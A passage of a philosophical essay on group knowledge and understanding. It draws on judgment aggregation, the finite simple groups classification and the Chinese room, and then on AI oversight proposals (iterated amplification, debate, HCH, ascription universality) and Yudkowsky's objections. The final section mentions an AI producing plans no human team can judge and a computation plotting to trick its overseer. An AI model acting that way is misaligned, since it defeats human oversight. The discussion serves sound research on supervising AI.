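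The result also depends on the procedure, even when the members' beliefs stay the same. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes a case where a retrial is due if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the appellant was forced to confess. One judge believes only the first, another believes only the second, and a third believes neither. If they vote on each ground separately, both fail and there is no retrial. If they vote on the retrial itself, it passes by two votes to one.

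A committee like the hospital's can therefore have a view of its own, but nobody on it understands why the view is right. A member asked to defend the decision can report the votes, but does not believe that all three conditions hold. Whether the committee itself could understand anything is a separate question. Any member who can count the votes could still work out the conclusion.

It may even be reasonable. Suppose each answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, mistakes are independent, and each condition was as likely to hold as not before the vote. A two-to-one vote for a condition then makes it 80 per cent likely to hold, and the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. Judging alone, the physician would put this chance at 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13 per cent. So after seeing the votes, every member should move from firm opposition to near indifference, provided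 they trust their colleagues as much as themselves.

### What the models assume about communication and reasoning

That calculation only works if people vote sincerely, and the committee's procedure gives them a reason not to. The physician wants the committee to reject the drug. If he falsely votes that it is unsafe, he and the pharmacist form a majority on that condition, and the committee rejects the drug. Pooling fails in a similar way if the baker hides where she bought her flour.

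Communication also takes time and effort. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that these can grow rapidly with the size of a group, that people can exchange only so much information, and that denser messages are more prone to error. In Crescenzi's model, everyone tells everyone else their whole state of knowledge in every round. Three people form three pairs, but the roughly 3,000 members of ATLAS would form about 4.5 million. The reports would also be enormous, because each person would have to say what they would know in every possible state, and just 20 yes-or-no facts allow more than a million states. Physicists instead pass on short tables of corrections, which leave out most of what their makers know.

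Crescenzi's conversations end in common knowledge, meaning everyone knows the answer, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses showed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that, strictly speaking, practical systems cannot attain this. If Kim emails the others about valve 4, she can't be sure they got the message until they reply. They can't be sure she got the reply until she answers, and however many replies follow, whoever sends the last one can't be sure it arrived. Teams usually manage without common knowledge, since a repair crew, for example, only needs to know which valve to replace.

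The assumption that matters most for the repository argument is that people know everything that follows from what they know. Possible-worlds models have this consequence because a theorem is true in every possible world where its axioms are true, so anyone who knows the axioms already knows the theorem, however long the proof. In such a model of the ten-lemma proof, all ten people would know the theorem before any of them started work. Crescenzi relaxes the usual assumptions about introspection but keeps this one, and List and Pettit similarly assume that each member accepts everything that follows from their judgements. Liu and Wang's logic can express who is able to prove which lemma, but it does not explain why a proof might be too long for one person.

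## Does the group understand, or do its members only trust one another?

Nobody has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, according to Ronald Solomon, who is helping to rewrite it. Even reviewers skipped parts. Paul Fong admitted that he had not followed all the details of a 260-page paper by Jonathan Alperin, Richard Brauer and Daniel Gorenstein, and Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter. In *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2021) use this history to argue that any good account of the theorem's standing must be social. But it is not obvious whether the mathematicians, as a group, know the theorem, understand it, or merely trust one another about it.

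### Knowing on other people's evidence

Hardwig based his argument on a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events involving charmed particles. One of the physicists, William Bugg, told him that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper had been calculated. Even someone who lived long enough to do all the work alone would not have solved this problem, because Bugg expected another group to find a much better technique within three years.

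Hardwig's five-person chain has the same structure. Suppose Anna has proved m and Ben has proved n. Carl relies on Anna for m and has proved that m implies o. Dora relies on Ben for n and on Carl for o, and has proved that n and o together imply p. Emil relies entirely on Dora for p. In the classification, m could be the Feit–Thompson theorem and p could be the claim that no simple group is missing from the list. Emil could be a mathematician in another field who uses the list.

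One option is that Dora and Emil know p without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without understanding it. Hardwig, who has no idea what a quark is, imagines a physicist with unsurpassed credentials telling him that quarks are fundamental particles. It seems more natural to say only that Hardwig would know the sentence is true. Emil is better off, because he knows what a simple group is and lacks only the reasons why the list is complete. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, counts such a gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable results of accepting epistemic dependence uncritically.

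The other option is that the five know p together and none of them knows it individually. Dora may then say "we know" but not "I know". This keeps the old idea that whoever knows something must understand it and have the evidence, but the knower is no longer a person, or even a collection of people who each know. If whoever knows must understand, and only the community knows, then the community must understand. Hardwig did not explain how it could.

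Hardwig thought this second option might be easier to accept, but he also found it disturbing, because it shows how much reason depends on trust. Dora can object to Anna's proof, but if she lacks Anna's training, only Anna and her fellow specialists can judge whether the objection is any good. Dora may do better to ask whether Anna is honest or is covering for a colleague. Such questions matter less between equals, who can test the argument itself. In the classification, even specialists often had to judge the author because they could not judge the whole argument.

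### Who knows the classification theorem?

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish three things people might mean by knowing a proof or its theorem. Someone may know that the theorem is correct, perhaps because an expert said so. They may know the proof roughly as people know a city, meaning that they understand its overall shape and key steps and can carry out most of those steps. Or they may know the theorem because they have correctly worked through the proof, whether or not they invented it.

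Knowing the classification in the first sense requires a justified true belief and, on their account, no unanswered reason for doubt. For example, if you do a long division correctly but an equally careful friend gets a different answer, you lose your knowledge of the answer until you resolve the disagreement.

Group theorists had reason for doubt, because they knew that many of the papers contained "local" errors, which they expected to repair without changing the result. Gorenstein reported the prevailing opinion that too many people had approached the subject from different directions to have overlooked an important possibility. But Solomon recalled David Goldschmidt asking John Thompson, of the Feit–Thompson theorem, to imagine that he had died and that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found a missing simple group, and Thompson replying that he would have no chance.

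Thompson did not say that a group was missing, but his answer weakens Gorenstein's reassurance. Suppose that, proof aside, there was initially a 10 per cent chance that a group was missing. If years of work by many people would have uncovered it nine times out of ten, their failure to find one lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If they would have uncovered it only one time in five, the chance is still about 8 per cent. So most of the confidence has to come from the proof, even though it contains errors.

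No one knows the theorem from working through the whole proof. Gorenstein came closest to knowing the proof the way one knows a city, but Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take his imprecise estimates of its length as a sign that his understanding was also limited.

Habgood-Coote's Fragmented Knowledge account, proposed in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, says that a group can know the answer to a question if its members know parts of the answer and the whole answer is available for the group to act on. Suppose the question is which finite simple groups exist and why there are no others. On this account, the mathematical community did not know the full answer in 1981, because nobody could supply a complete proof of the quasithin case. After the later repairs, it probably did. It could lose this knowledge if the remaining experts died and nobody else could use their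 papers, even if every mathematician still believed the theorem.

That seems right, though "available" is vague. An answer that takes a week of emails to assemble is surely available, but one that takes ten years of retraining may not be. Klausen (2015), in *Group knowledge*, defends a still more liberal account, which demands little of the psychology behind a group's knowledge. He applies the same standard to groups as to individuals. An individual can know a theorem while asleep, for example, so a group should be able to know something that nobody is thinking about.

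### Knowledge in a library

Karl Popper thought knowledge could exist without anyone knowing it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he distinguished physical things and states of mind from the contents of theories, problems and arguments. People create these contents, but can then discover things about them that nobody intended, as they did with prime numbers. Popper held that a book of logarithms printed by a computer and never read would still contain knowledge, because somebody could read and use it.

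He supported this with two thought experiments. Suppose a disaster destroys all our machines and everyone's memory of how to make and use them, but leaves the libraries and our ability to learn from books. Civilisation could recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, recovery might take thousands of years. The comparison shows how much books matter to people who can learn from them, but not that the books contain knowledge before anyone reads them, because one could equally say that they let people acquire it again.

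On Popper's view, the classification would remain objective knowledge if every group theorist died tomorrow. But he also thought, as Gupta and Pruthi (2026) describe in *Beyond World Models*, that understanding a theory requires knowing what problem it was meant to solve. Someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. They would not understand the model as a solution to a problem. A library can store a description of Bohr's problem, but a reader still has to see how the model solves it.

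Alexander Bird gave a more social version of knowledge without a knower in his paper *Social Knowing* (2010). He imagined a Dr N, who publishes a discovery in a peer-reviewed journal. Few people read it. Some years later Dr N is dead, and the editor, referees and readers have all died or forgotten the paper. Then a Professor O finds it through an index and uses it in her own work. Bird thinks the discovery was part of scientific knowledge the whole time, even when nobody remembered it.

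Bird's account focuses on how the institutions of science work. They produce statements, have ways of filtering out false ones, and make the results available for further research and action. The classification fits this description fairly well, since mathematicians publish, referee and cite its parts. It fits least well on filtering, because Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think referees probably did not read the longest papers in full, so the filtering relied partly on trust in the authors.

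Jennifer Lackey objected in *Socially Extended Knowledge* (2014) that this separates knowledge from the things we need it for. Suppose Dr N published a paper showing that a common drug is dangerous for people with a certain gene, but everyone has forgotten it. Doctors go on prescribing the drug, and health officials honestly say they know of no danger. It would be strange to add that the medical community knows about the danger. The community could find out, but it cannot act on the discovery or answer for it. New evidence against the discovery would cause a similar problem, because nobody would connect it to the forgotten paper.

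Bird could reply that individuals also fail to use what they know. You may know where your passport is and still not think of it while packing. But a reminder is usually enough for you to recall it, whereas the medical community needs someone to search the right index. This is partly a difference of degree, and a community with a thorough index that everyone consults might deserve to be called knowledgeable.

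Lackey's objection is much weaker against the classification, which mathematicians believe and use every day. They have more trouble defending it when questioned. A number theorist who is asked why a particular case is complete will refer the question to a group theorist, who may refer it to a colleague. If that chain still ends with somebody who can answer, the community can defend the theorem even though most of its members can't. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Lackey ties a group's belief to what a significant share of its operative members, those with authority over the matter, believe. The classification could meet that requirement even if most of those members believed the theorem on trust.

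### Can a group grasp anything?

Kenneth Boyd's paper *Group Understanding* describes two accounts of group understanding. On a deflationary account, a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. On an inflationary account, whether the group understands does not depend solely on whether its members do. Mathematicians as a whole do not understand the classification on the deflationary account, since most have never studied the proof. Even the handful who are rewriting the proof understand it as a group only if a general grasp of the whole is enough. On the inflationary account, they could understand more than this, but its defenders would then have to explain what the group does that amounts to understanding.

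In *Collective Understanding* (2020), Sven Delarivière treats understanding as a matter of abilities and argues that we should sometimes regard groups as having it. On this approach, group theorists understand the classification if they are organised well enough that they can explain, apply and correct it together. A hundred specialists who never speak to one another have the same knowledge as a hundred who do, but can answer far fewer questions.

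Many people will object that understanding involves grasping how things fit together, which happens in one mind. Henri Poincaré, whom Gupta and Pruthi quote, observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order and not another. Imagine two people who have each read half of a detective novel. A window is broken in chapter 2, and the gardener has a bandaged hand in chapter 20. Together they have read every sentence, but neither suspects the gardener. If they talk, one of them may see the connection, but then that person has grasped it. It is hard to believe that the pair could grasp the connection if neither person saw it.

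A defender of group understanding can accept this for each connection but deny that one person has to grasp them all. A proof in ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, so five people could cover every pair if each understood how the parts in nine different pairs are related. This works if the important relationships involve only two parts at a time, but the five may still miss the point of the proof if it depends on seeing all ten parts together.

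The objection can also set too high a standard for understanding. A mathematician who understands the long proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem does not have all of it in mind at once. She looks things up and can bring together whichever parts a question requires. A group can do something similar by talking, though more slowly, but no single member has the experience of seeing the answer. If understanding requires that experience, groups don't understand, but it is not obvious that the experience matters more than being able to answer.

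### Lifting a piano together

Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, thinks that such arguments for group minds misread ordinary sentences like "we solved the problem". His comparison is with "we lifted a piano", which can mean two things:

- separately: (each x of us)(∃e)(x is an agent of e, and e is a lifting of a piano)
- together: (∃e)(each x of us)(x is an agent of e, and e is a lifting of a piano).

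Here ∃e means "there is an event e". In the first case, each person lifts a piano, perhaps on different days. In the second, there is one lifting, to which everybody contributes. The two differ only in the order of "there is an event" and "each of us", and neither refers to an additional agent. Similarly, when we say that mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, we mean that many people contributed to one result, and we need not suppose that a group mind did it.

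This also applies when nobody could have succeeded alone. Ludwig discusses a team whose members each remember how to assemble part of a radio. The members' separate memories and their knowledge of whom to ask fully explain how they build one, even though we may say that the team remembers how. He also imagines three people who solve a problem together by each devoting a lifetime to it, one after another. Because they were never alive at the same time, he thinks there was no group to do any thinking. The classification is a little like this, because when Otto Hölder asked for an overview of all the finite simple groups in 1892, the people who closed the quasithin gap in 2004 had not been born.

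Ludwig's main target is a 2010 paper by Georg Theiner, Colin Allen and Robert Goldstone. They relied on a parity principle, which holds that a group is thinking if it does something that would count as thinking in one person's head. Ludwig replies that "doing the same thing" is ambiguous. If it only means giving the same answers to the same questions, the principle leaves out what happens in between, which he regards as essential to thinking. If it means going through the same process, we must already know that the process is thinking, and we learn nothing new by imagining it inside a head.

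Theiner, in *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, gives examples that are harder to explain by adding up what the members do. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dark water. A lone fish swims more slowly in the dark but is barely better than chance at staying there. In a shoal, the fish also keep close to their neighbours, so when a few reach a dark patch and slow down, the rest turn towards it. Larger shoals do this more accurately. The shoal can therefore follow changes in the light that no single fish can track.

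Theiner accepts that it takes a further argument to show that such a group is a cognitive system in its own right. He points out that the same mathematical models describe how ants and honeybees choose a nest and how a primate's visual cortex judges motion. But a good description of a whole does not always show that the whole has a mind. Gupta and Pruthi discuss Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which can test whether 641 is a prime number. The dominoes don't understand prime numbers, even though the best explanation of why a certain domino never falls is that 641 is prime. This explanation concerns the whole arrangement, and nobody would find it by watching individual dominoes.

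Ludwig allows that a group could in principle have a mind of its own, and claims only that the usual examples don't show that any group has one. The repository argument can accept this, because it only requires people to reach results together. Ludwig's view still limits what "we understand the proof" can mean. He compares a solution that nobody has in mind as a whole to a house design spread over separate blueprints for each floor. The full design exists, even though no extra mind sees it.

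### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself locked in a room while people outside passed him questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. Rules in English tell him which Chinese symbols to send back. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Suppose he receives a story about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle sends back the Chinese for "no", but he has no idea that the story is about food.

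Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since he does everything the computer would do and understands no Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the paper he works on, and the whole system understands Chinese. Inflationary accounts of group understanding similarly credit a group with an understanding that its members lack.

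Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still would not understand Chinese, so he thought nothing in the system would.

This answer assumes that if something inside Searle understands Chinese, Searle must understand it too. His critics deny this. If you asked him in English what the symbol for "hamburger" meant, he would say he didn't know, but if you asked in Chinese, you would get a correct definition. The critics might say that his brain now supports two minds, one of which knows no Chinese. This is strange, but Searle's argument gives no independent reason to reject it. And a whole doesn't necessarily lack what its parts lack. In the ten-lemma example, ten people together proved a theorem that none of them proved alone.

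Searle later described a version in which a gym full of English speakers pass signals to one another like the units of a neural network. Nobody in the gym understands Chinese, and he thought it absurd to say that the gym does. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in 1990 that no neuron in a brain understands English either, although the whole brain does. Searle agreed that brains understand, but attributed this to their biology and not to the pattern of signals alone. If he is right, a group doesn't understand merely because its members are organised like a mind.

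Each of the mathematicians understands a piece of the proof, whereas Searle in the room understands none of the Chinese. So in their case the dispute is only about how the pieces fit together. A second difference is that Searle stipulated that the room would answer every question correctly, and real groups often can't.

### Tests that a group can fail

We can at least test what a group is able to do. A test of the group, and not just of its best member, should use questions that its members can answer only together. The question about weakening an assumption in lemma 2 of the ten-lemma proof was one of these.

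*Answering why-questions.* Gupta and Pruthi list abilities that Jeremy Avigad associates with understanding a proof, including picking out the key steps, explaining why a step was natural and giving an overview. Group theorists can do much of this. For example, they can explain why the Feit–Thompson theorem gave them a way to divide up the problem. But the best answer to why there are exactly 26 exceptions is that 26 are left after all the cases. There may be a deeper reason that nobody has found. Short proofs can have this problem too. Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. According to Gupta and Pruthi, many mathematicians can easily check it but struggle to understand it.

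*Repairing an error.* The community passed this test with the quasithin case, though it took more than twenty years. A harder test would come if someone discovered a simple group that is not on the list. Kenny Easwaran has proposed that a proof should be "convertible", meaning that a counterexample to the theorem could be traced to the step that fails. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell note that he describes this as something an individual could do, but a community could do it too. Somebody would work out which case should have covered the new simple group and pass it to a specialist in that case. If the argument there were a single chain of 500 statements, with the first true of the new group and the last false, the specialist could find the mistake in nine checks by testing the middle statement and then repeatedly halving the part that contains the mistake. If the faulty step relied on somebody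 else's theorem, another specialist would take over. Nobody would need to have read the whole proof, but each case would need a living specialist.

*Extending the result.* Mathematicians often prove a new theorem about finite simple groups by checking it for every group on the classification's list. That shows they can use the classification, which anyone who trusted it could do. Adapting the methods of the proof to a new kind of object is much better evidence of understanding. Michael Aschbacher has done this with structures called fusion systems, partly in the hope of simplifying the original proof. His success mainly shows what he and a few collaborators understand.

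*Training successors.* Stephen Smith, who worked with Aschbacher on the quasithin repair, warned in 2015 that the experts could die, retire or forget. Steingart's worry about "uninvention" includes the possibility that nobody could then correct local errors. One could test this while the experts are still alive by giving newcomers part of the published proof with a mistake added, without help from its original authors. Zhu and colleagues recommend "tested handover" where expertise is spread over several people, and warn that an assessor may confuse rehearsed responses with understanding. So the newcomers should also answer questions they haven't been prepared for.

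If understanding consists of abilities, as Delarivière holds, a group that kept passing varied tests of this kind would understand. Zhu and colleagues also define collective understanding by what members can do together, without assuming a collective mind, though they would treat any test result as uncertain evidence. Defining understanding by abilities would also explain how a community could understand what it knows, which Hardwig's second option leaves unexplained. For Habgood-Coote, success in answering and repairing would be good evidence that the whole answer is available to the group, and so that the group knows it.

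For Bird and Popper, knowledge can exist even if a group passes none of these tests. The community in Bird's example would fail all four on Dr N's discovery while the paper lay forgotten. For Lackey, passing would show that a group can answer for what it claims to know, but its members would also have to believe the claim for the group to know it. Ludwig could accept that a group had passed but say this means only that its members had each contributed. Searle would not accept any performance as sufficient, since he thinks the Chinese room performs perfectly without understanding.

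Someone who thinks that grasping happens in one mind can accept the tests for individuals, but will say that nobody understands the whole answer when a why-question takes nine people to answer.

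## Could enough people, each seeing only a small part, carry out any reasoning at all?

The ten people in the ten-lemma proof each had ten years to learn the background for their part. Suppose each person had only a day and never saw the whole problem. Could enough such people together still carry out any piece of reasoning? This became a technical question when researchers proposed AI supervision methods that seem to work only if the answer is yes.

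### Judging work that no one person can judge

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or judging the system's attempts, but not if the task is too complicated for them to judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which combines solutions to easier problems into a training signal for harder ones. As OpenAI described it, people first show the system how to do very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line of a computer log is suspicious. They then take slightly larger tasks, break them into pieces the system can already do, and combine the results. The system learns from these solutions, and people repeat the process with larger tasks.

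If each round makes the tasks ten times larger, six rounds take the system from one line to a million. But suppose an intruder leaves two traces half a million lines apart, and each looks harmless on its own. Whoever divides the work has to ask for something that would include both, such as a list of every unusual login. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on algorithmic problems, so their results don't show that people can find good ways to divide messier ones.

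In debate, a related proposal, AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano wrote in *Towards formalizing universality* that whether either method can keep up with more capable AI seems to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. If some reasoning works but no team can carry it out, a machine that uses it may produce plans that no team can judge.

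### A tree of people

Christiano's idealised version of such a team is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He first described it in January 2016 and republished the description as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he could use the machine. Asking it a question is like asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies. Nobody could build this machine, but an AI system might learn to predict what each copy would say.

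Suppose Hugh has to find out whether n⁵ − n is a multiple of 30 for every whole number n. He sees that it is enough to check divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 separately, so he gives these questions to three copies of himself, A, B and C. Copy C splits its question again and tells the next three copies that n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1).

| Who | Question: is n⁵ − n a multiple of… | Answer |
|---|---|---|
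| Hugh | 30? | Yes, because A, B and C all say yes and 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 |
| A | 2? | Yes, because n⁵ and n are both even or both odd |
| B | 3? | Yes, because it has n − 1, n and n + 1 as factors, and one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3 |
| C | 5? | Yes, because Ca, Cb and Cc all say yes and cover every remainder |
| Ca | 5, if n leaves remainder 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 5? | Yes, because n, n − 1 or n + 1 is a multiple of 5 |
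| Cb | 5, if n leaves remainder 2? | Yes, because n² + 1 leaves the same remainder as 2² + 1 = 5, which is 0 |
| Cc | 5, if n leaves remainder 3? | Yes, because n² + 1 leaves the same remainder as 3² + 1 = 10, which is 0 |

Cb can answer without hearing about 30, and Hugh can finish without thinking about remainders. One person could easily follow all seven answers, but the procedure would be the same if each answer took a day. It is also wasteful, because B and C both need the factorisation and can't talk to each other, so each has to find it. A commenter on Christiano's post, who used a similar tree of lemmas, noted that a large tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

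Hugh has to ask his copies smaller questions than the one he was given. If he passed his question on unchanged, every copy would do the same and nobody would do any work. Christiano accepts that his definition does not settle what HCH would answer if the chain of questions never ended. Another commenter worried that HCH might then return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

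The same commenter asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That tree would have 1,111,111,111 people doing about three million years of work in total. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could refer to things without copying them out in full, but he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

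### When does one system know everything that another knows?

With "ascription universality," Christiano tries to define what such a tree would have to achieve. Roughly, a question-answering system such as HCH is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation.

To find out what A believes, we ask it. We can't always ask C, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a chess program gives up a pawn to attack sooner, we can assume that it is trying to win and infer that it values the attack more than the pawn. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, we can say it knows that 113,327 is prime. The main restriction is that the method of ascribing beliefs must not itself do the hard part of working out the answer. For example, we can't look up tomorrow's weather and then credit a thermostat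 with knowing the forecast.

One commenter objected that a system's outputs don't determine its beliefs, so the interpreter is deciding what the system believes. Christiano avoids choosing an interpretation by requiring A to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable interpretation gives. But he has no exact definition of "reasonable", and he calls this the biggest source of informality in his proposal.

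He also needs a way to compare two sets of beliefs. Requiring the better-informed set to be closer to the truth on every question would be too strict. Suppose a die has landed on 2 and you learn only that the number is even. You are better informed, but the chance you give to a 6 has risen from 1/6 to 1/3, which is further from the truth.

Christiano instead asks which set of beliefs an observer would trust. The first set, E₁, dominates the second, E₂, if

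E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every X and Φ of the following kinds:

- X is any quantity that cannot be arbitrarily large or small. For example, it could be 1 if a bridge is safe and 0 if it isn't.
- E stands for the observer's expectations, which are averages weighted by probability. In the bridge example, E[X] is the chance the observer gives to the bridge being safe.
- E₁[X] and E₂[X] are what the two sets of beliefs expect X to be.
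- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". Φ has to be simple to define, and it must be possible to confirm it by checking finitely many of the two sets' estimates to limited accuracy.

Suppose the observer hears that A gives the bridge a 90 per cent chance of being safe and C gives it 20 per cent. The right-hand side of the equation is then 0.9, A's estimate. For A to dominate C, the left-hand side must also be 0.9, so the observer has to adopt A's estimate and ignore C's. If hearing C's estimate would lower the observer's own to 0.7, the observer thinks C has noticed something that A missed.

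No fixed A can dominate every C, because there are always more sophisticated computations. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C, and writes A[C] for the version that has to deal with C. He hopes that A[C] need only be slightly more powerful than C, for example that for some constant k, a tree with a budget of kn could dominate any tree with a budget of n. This limit makes his question harder than Deutsch's, since Deutsch allows people unlimited time.

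### Why the standard depends on a point of view

The equation fails whenever the observer knows a fact that A doesn't. If I toss a coin and see how it lands, A can still only assign heads a probability of 50 per cent, so A does not dominate anything from my point of view. In Christiano's example, a debate he judges may be universal from his perspective, but he could not say the same of a debate judged by Alice unless he believed she knew everything he knows.

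He would have preferred to compare knowledge or justified belief directly, but didn't know how to define them. He instead defined the trust of a particular observer, who may be wrong. If C makes a plan to trick A, dominance means that the observer doesn't expect the plan to work. C might still succeed by luck if the plan relies on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true.

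This is a problem if people in the tree may read only short, simple messages, which Christiano thinks may be necessary because strange inputs could make them behave badly. They then lose any knowledge that depends on seeing a lot at once, so the tree cannot be universal from the point of view of someone who still has that knowledge. One could instead judge it from the point of view of someone who knows less. Christiano compares this to learning that people who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do good. He would find that reassuring, although the AI might still cause a disaster that any chemist could predict. He hopes for a better definition of universality that does not depend on an observer.

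### Following deductions and interpreting simulations

Christiano tests his definition on a computation that searches through many programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of old questions. The computation then uses f to answer new ones. Because f has a good record, its beliefs deserve some trust, and HCH cannot simply ignore them.

In his deduction example, f reasons from a few axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow each deduction and see how well the axioms explain the old answers. Suppose HCH initially gives the axioms a 1 per cent chance of being true, and f should be right 90 per cent of the time if they are true and 50 per cent if they are not. After 18 right answers out of 20, Bayes' theorem raises the chance that the axioms are true to about 94 per cent. HCH can then repeat f's deductions about new cases and reach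 the same beliefs.

In the modelling example, f simulates a physical situation and reads off what happens. HCH can test the simulation against the old answers in the same way, but it may not be able to tell what information f contains. If f simulates a room with Alice and Bob in it atom by atom, we could describe f as having many beliefs about them, though it only stores the positions of atoms. HCH has to find a rule that connects patterns of atoms to people, which Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis. He hopes that finding this rule won't be much harder than finding the simulation.

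Christiano expects more difficulty with reasoning unlike ours. In his example, a method f predicts the stock market by filling a large table with numbers that satisfy certain constraints and maximise a certain formula, then reading off one entry. The other entries may represent accurate beliefs about other things, but they are unlabelled. There may be an argument for why the method works, but it could be much longer than the method, and Christiano doubts that every good method has an understandable argument for it. HCH would have to notice that f works, guess what each row represents, and prefer an interpretation that explains both the constraints and the successful predictions. Christiano calls this discussion "pretty speculative".

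He worries mainly about opaque computations that "just work", and less about a program that designs another program. If f contains good reasons to expect the new program to work, a tree that understands f will understand those reasons too.

### Inventing an algorithm in a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that the tree could do even some things that humans have already done. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagined people who live for one day, start with arithmetic, and are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

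Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Hessian-free optimisation chooses each adjustment based on how steeply the error falls in different directions and how quickly that steepness changes. As Martens explained in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010), the method finds a good step by repeatedly calculating the effect of the Hessian, the full table of these changes, on one direction at a time, without ever building the table itself.

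Yudkowsky picked this method because he couldn't think of an everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in a design. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he thought the method itself requires a mathematical understanding of calculus. Even if a good metaphor existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

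By assumption, nobody in the tree has time to learn the relevant mathematics. So if the tree invents the method, the people in it must be carrying out steps of a larger reasoning process that they don't understand, in effect running an AI by hand. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Christiano had described people who live for a day and pass along one another's phone numbers without any concept of the global picture, and Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's thought experiment.

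This matters for supervising AI because people's good intentions apply only to what they understand. If kind people each operate one part of a Turing machine, their kindness doesn't make the machine's plans kind. People who don't know what Hessian-free optimisation is can't tell whether the machine is using it for good or evil. Yudkowsky thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but Christiano's training method needs many examples of a person's complete work, and Christiano couldn't collect enough if each took a month. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the people might also be less clever than average, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

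The objection is stronger for inventing the method than for using it. The central calculation needs only subtraction and division. If the slope is 6 at one point and 6.2 after a move of 0.1, it is changing at a rate of 2. Someone who had just learned algebra could do this and might understand why it works. The hard part is realising that such calculations can replace the whole table, because nobody has had time to learn what the table is for.

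### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed that good people can together do something harmful. He hoped to achieve safety by starting with people or systems that are not pursuing anything harmful and combining them without introducing such a pursuit, rather than by relying on the people's goodness to carry over to the whole. This answers part of the worry about intentions, but it doesn't explain how the tree could invent the method.

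Yudkowsky gave the example of a Go program that improves if it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Combining many runs of the program would not take it past that point, and people who each have only a short time to think might have a similar limit. Christiano conceded in response that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

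Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can divide cognitive work, and that the way to settle it was to "actually run the experiment". He wanted to find simple tasks about which they would make different predictions, rather than test Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected that with moderate training, people could learn to divide even Yudkowsky's task without acting as "human transistors", and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When somebody asked two years later whether these had appeared, he said progress was reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

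A missed forecast isn't evidence that the task can't be divided. But Christiano said the questions his team was then working on were easier than Yudkowsky's, so even success on those would not have settled the disagreement.

### Spreading a scientist's knowledge across many heads

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked how people could divide a problem that would take a great scientist a year. Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist working for a year. Together they would have about 1,900 times as much time. The commenter thought they probably could, but that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one with a week, although they would have about 10,000 times as much time in total.

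The commenter's reason was that each newcomer has to catch up. If it takes two days to learn what others have discovered, someone with a week has five days left to add to it. If everyone has only ten minutes, nobody can add anything, however many people take part. A different commenter thought that even a week might be too short for the most interesting scientific problems, because each scientist could spend it learning earlier work and then vanish.

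Christiano replied that nobody has to keep the whole theory in mind. One person could be responsible for constraint A and another for constraint B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both A and B" and asks the first two for details. Suppose A is that a whole number's square ends in 6, and B is that the number is between 10 and 15. A third person who knows neither constraint can suggest numbers to the other two until both accept 14.

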